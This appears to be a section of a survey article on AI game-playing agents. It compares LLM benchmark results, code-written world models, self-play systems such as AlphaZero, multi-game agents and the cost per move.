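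In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of 100 popular games, mainly from Apple's App Store, and had it write a simplified browser version of each. People then played the drafts and asked for corrections, an average of 4.7 times per game. The process took about half an hour per game.

Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes each. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got the same two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their next actions. The models could keep notes, and the best one reached 8.5% of the median human score.

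This average makes the models look worse on a typical game than they were. Ying and colleagues set each median human score to 100, raised any model score below 1 to 1, and took the geometric mean, which very low values pull down strongly. Suppose a model scores 1 in 35 games and 27 in the other 65. Its geometric mean is

$$1^{0.35}\times 27^{0.65}\approx 8.5,$$

while its ordinary average is about 18. The real results had roughly this shape. The models got almost nowhere in 30% to 40% of the games and mostly reached 10% to 30% of the human score in the rest. Memory, planning and learning how a game works were the weakest points. Slow reactions were not the main problem, because the models did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games.

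GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are older than models that scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, so newer models would probably do far better on these games too. The pauses are a more lasting problem, and even with the game pausing, the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people to finish two minutes of play.

Luo and colleagues describe two tests of how well models play when a game keeps running while they think. On four public benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from 52.1 to 17.6 when the games no longer paused. The score of a much smaller model, trained on recordings of people playing, fell from 33.9 to 29.5, which put it ahead. In the other test, GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per reply, long enough that a good decision was often a bad one by the time it arrived. It beat a faster model in five of six types of game when the games paused, but when they kept running, it averaged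 1.51 out of 100 and the faster model averaged 13.51.

### Letting the model write the player

A program that the model has already written doesn't have this delay. It can also include a copy of the game for trying out moves, which gave the search agents their advantage in *Aliens* and *Boulderdash*.

Luo and colleagues describe two systems that build a copy of a game in code. In Code World Models, the language model gets the rules in plain words and some recorded play, then writes functions that determine which moves are legal, what each move changes and when the game is over. The system corrects these functions before a match and doesn't change them during it. For games with hidden information, such as cards in an opponent's hand, the model also writes code that estimates what the player can't see. Twin starts without the rules. It writes code for its guess at how the game works, replays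 its past moves through the code to check whether it predicts what happened, and then searches for good moves inside the copy. Because Twin has to learn the rules, an action that wins nothing can still be worth taking if it shows, for example, how collisions work.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar on its own when ARC Prize let it run code during ARC-AGI-3. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding a path, then added one for combat, one that predicted where the patrols would go, and one that compared its predictions with the actual board. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had no such tools.

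Programs also help in games that are too large to copy. Voyager, a 2023 *Minecraft* system, saved working code and reused it as skills. In 2026, four agents running Gemini 4 Argon wrote 2,783 programs for *Minecraft* and defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, after about 27 hours. According to Luo and colleagues, the team behind the run describes it as the first time an AI has completed the game from start to finish without human help. It was a single run on the "Easy" difficulty setting, and the agents controlled their characters through a programming library rather than a keyboard and mouse. The library already included commands for tasks such as walking to a given place.

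In a controlled study of *NetHack*, a dungeon game descended from *Rogue*, models given a library of such ready-made actions, written as code, got nearly three times as far as they did with single keystrokes. The cost of running the model also fell by 86%. People supplied the library, so the study doesn't show how well models can write these actions themselves.

A natural next step would be to create players with the evolutionary search that Siper and colleagues used for level generators, in which a model rewrites the best programs over many rounds. The programs would be scored by win rate, which is a more direct measure than a formula for level quality. However, a program can also win by exploiting a fault, as ScriptDoctor's search player did with the wizard and the rogue.

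### Players trained on one game

The strongest players in many games come from training on that game alone. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starts with the rules and a neural network that knows nothing. For any position $s$, the network produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win. A search program uses both to look ahead, and its choices are usually better than the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays against itself in this way, and after each game the training reduces

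$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a,$$

where $z$ is the actual result and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to move $a$. (A further term keeps the network's weights small.) The first part teaches the network to predict the winner. If it gave a position 0.2 and the player went on to win, so that $z=1$, the penalty is 0.64. The second part teaches it to propose at once the moves that the search found only after looking ahead. The next search then starts from better guesses.

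DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of its time. Another DeepMind system, AlphaStar, reached Grandmaster level in the real-time strategy game *StarCraft II*. It learned first from recordings of human matches and then by playing against many variants of itself, which kept it from specialising against a single opponent.

A trained player's strength in one game doesn't carry over to another. AlphaZero's training method works for both chess and Go, but the network trained on chess can't play Go. Even small changes within one game can make a trained player fail. Luo and colleagues cite experiments with Atari games in which players failed after the game switched to a different mode.

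### Players trained on many games

Some newer systems train a single network on many games so that part of what it learns will transfer between them. SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, follows instructions in everyday language in commercial 3D games such as *No Man's Sky*. NitroGen takes no instructions and learns to play short stretches from what is on the screen, in games as different as *The Witcher 3* and *Rocket League*.

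Agents seem to transfer mostly their handling of the controls to new games. Luo and colleagues varied the amount of data, the number of game worlds and the size of the model across 120 training runs. The models improved in almost every world early in training, but later improved only in worlds that were in the training data or resembled it. Transfer was similarly limited in a test on browser games. A small model trained on two or three games succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts at the first task in two new games. It failed all 30 attempts at the second, longer task, as did every other method.

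Generated games can supply the variety that such training needs. In Game2Player, one agent turned web games into 568 working environments, and other agents played them. Training on 307 hours of that play raised a nine-billion-parameter model's progress on a separate set of games from 30.0% to 53.1%. Even very simple games can help a little. In *LMGAME-BENCH*, further training on small Sokoban boards raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score in a simplified *Tetris* from 9.0 to 17.6, but training on *Tetris* itself raised it to 49.5.

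### Price and strength

The cost per move differs enormously between these players. Li and colleagues' prompts used about 5,000 tokens per step with ordinary models and 8,000 with reasoning models. If the extra 3,000 tokens are reasoning, and so count as output, the cost of one move follows from the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens:

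$$5{,}000\times\frac{\$8}{10^6}+3{,}000\times\frac{\$40}{10^6}=\$0.16.$$

The ten-move Sokoban level would cost $1.60 and a game of 500 moves would cost $80. Reusing the unchanged part of the prompt would lower these costs, and longer reasoning would raise them. ARC Prize paid people about $18 for each game they completed. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for more than a thousand completed games, which is far more than the test contains.

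| Player | Needs for a new game | Work per move | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model choosing each move | A text or image of the game, sometimes no rules | A model call, roughly $0.16 in the estimate above | Fewer actions than most people in ARC-AGI-3, poor when the game doesn't wait |
| Program written by a model | Rules or some recorded play, and a way to run code | Ordinary computing | Perfect on small puzzles, otherwise as good as the code |
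| Hand-written search agent | A copy of the game to try moves in | Many simulated moves | 100% in *Aliens*, 4% to 56% in *Boulderdash* |
| AlphaZero, AlphaStar | A simulator and very long training | A trained network, plus search for AlphaZero | At or above the best humans in chess and Go, Grandmaster level in *StarCraft II* |
| SIMA 2, NitroGen | Little for a similar game, further training for a distant one | A trained network | Can act in many games, weaker where the world is unfamiliar |

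The second row is often the best value for testing a newly generated game. The game already runs, so the program can practise on it, and a few requests to a strong model cost less than having the model play thousands of levels move by move. Self-play is worthwhile when the game will be used long enough to justify the training, or when players expect a champion-level opponent. A model that chooses each move is the easiest to set up, and it is the only one of the five that can start on an unknown game without rules, recordings or code.
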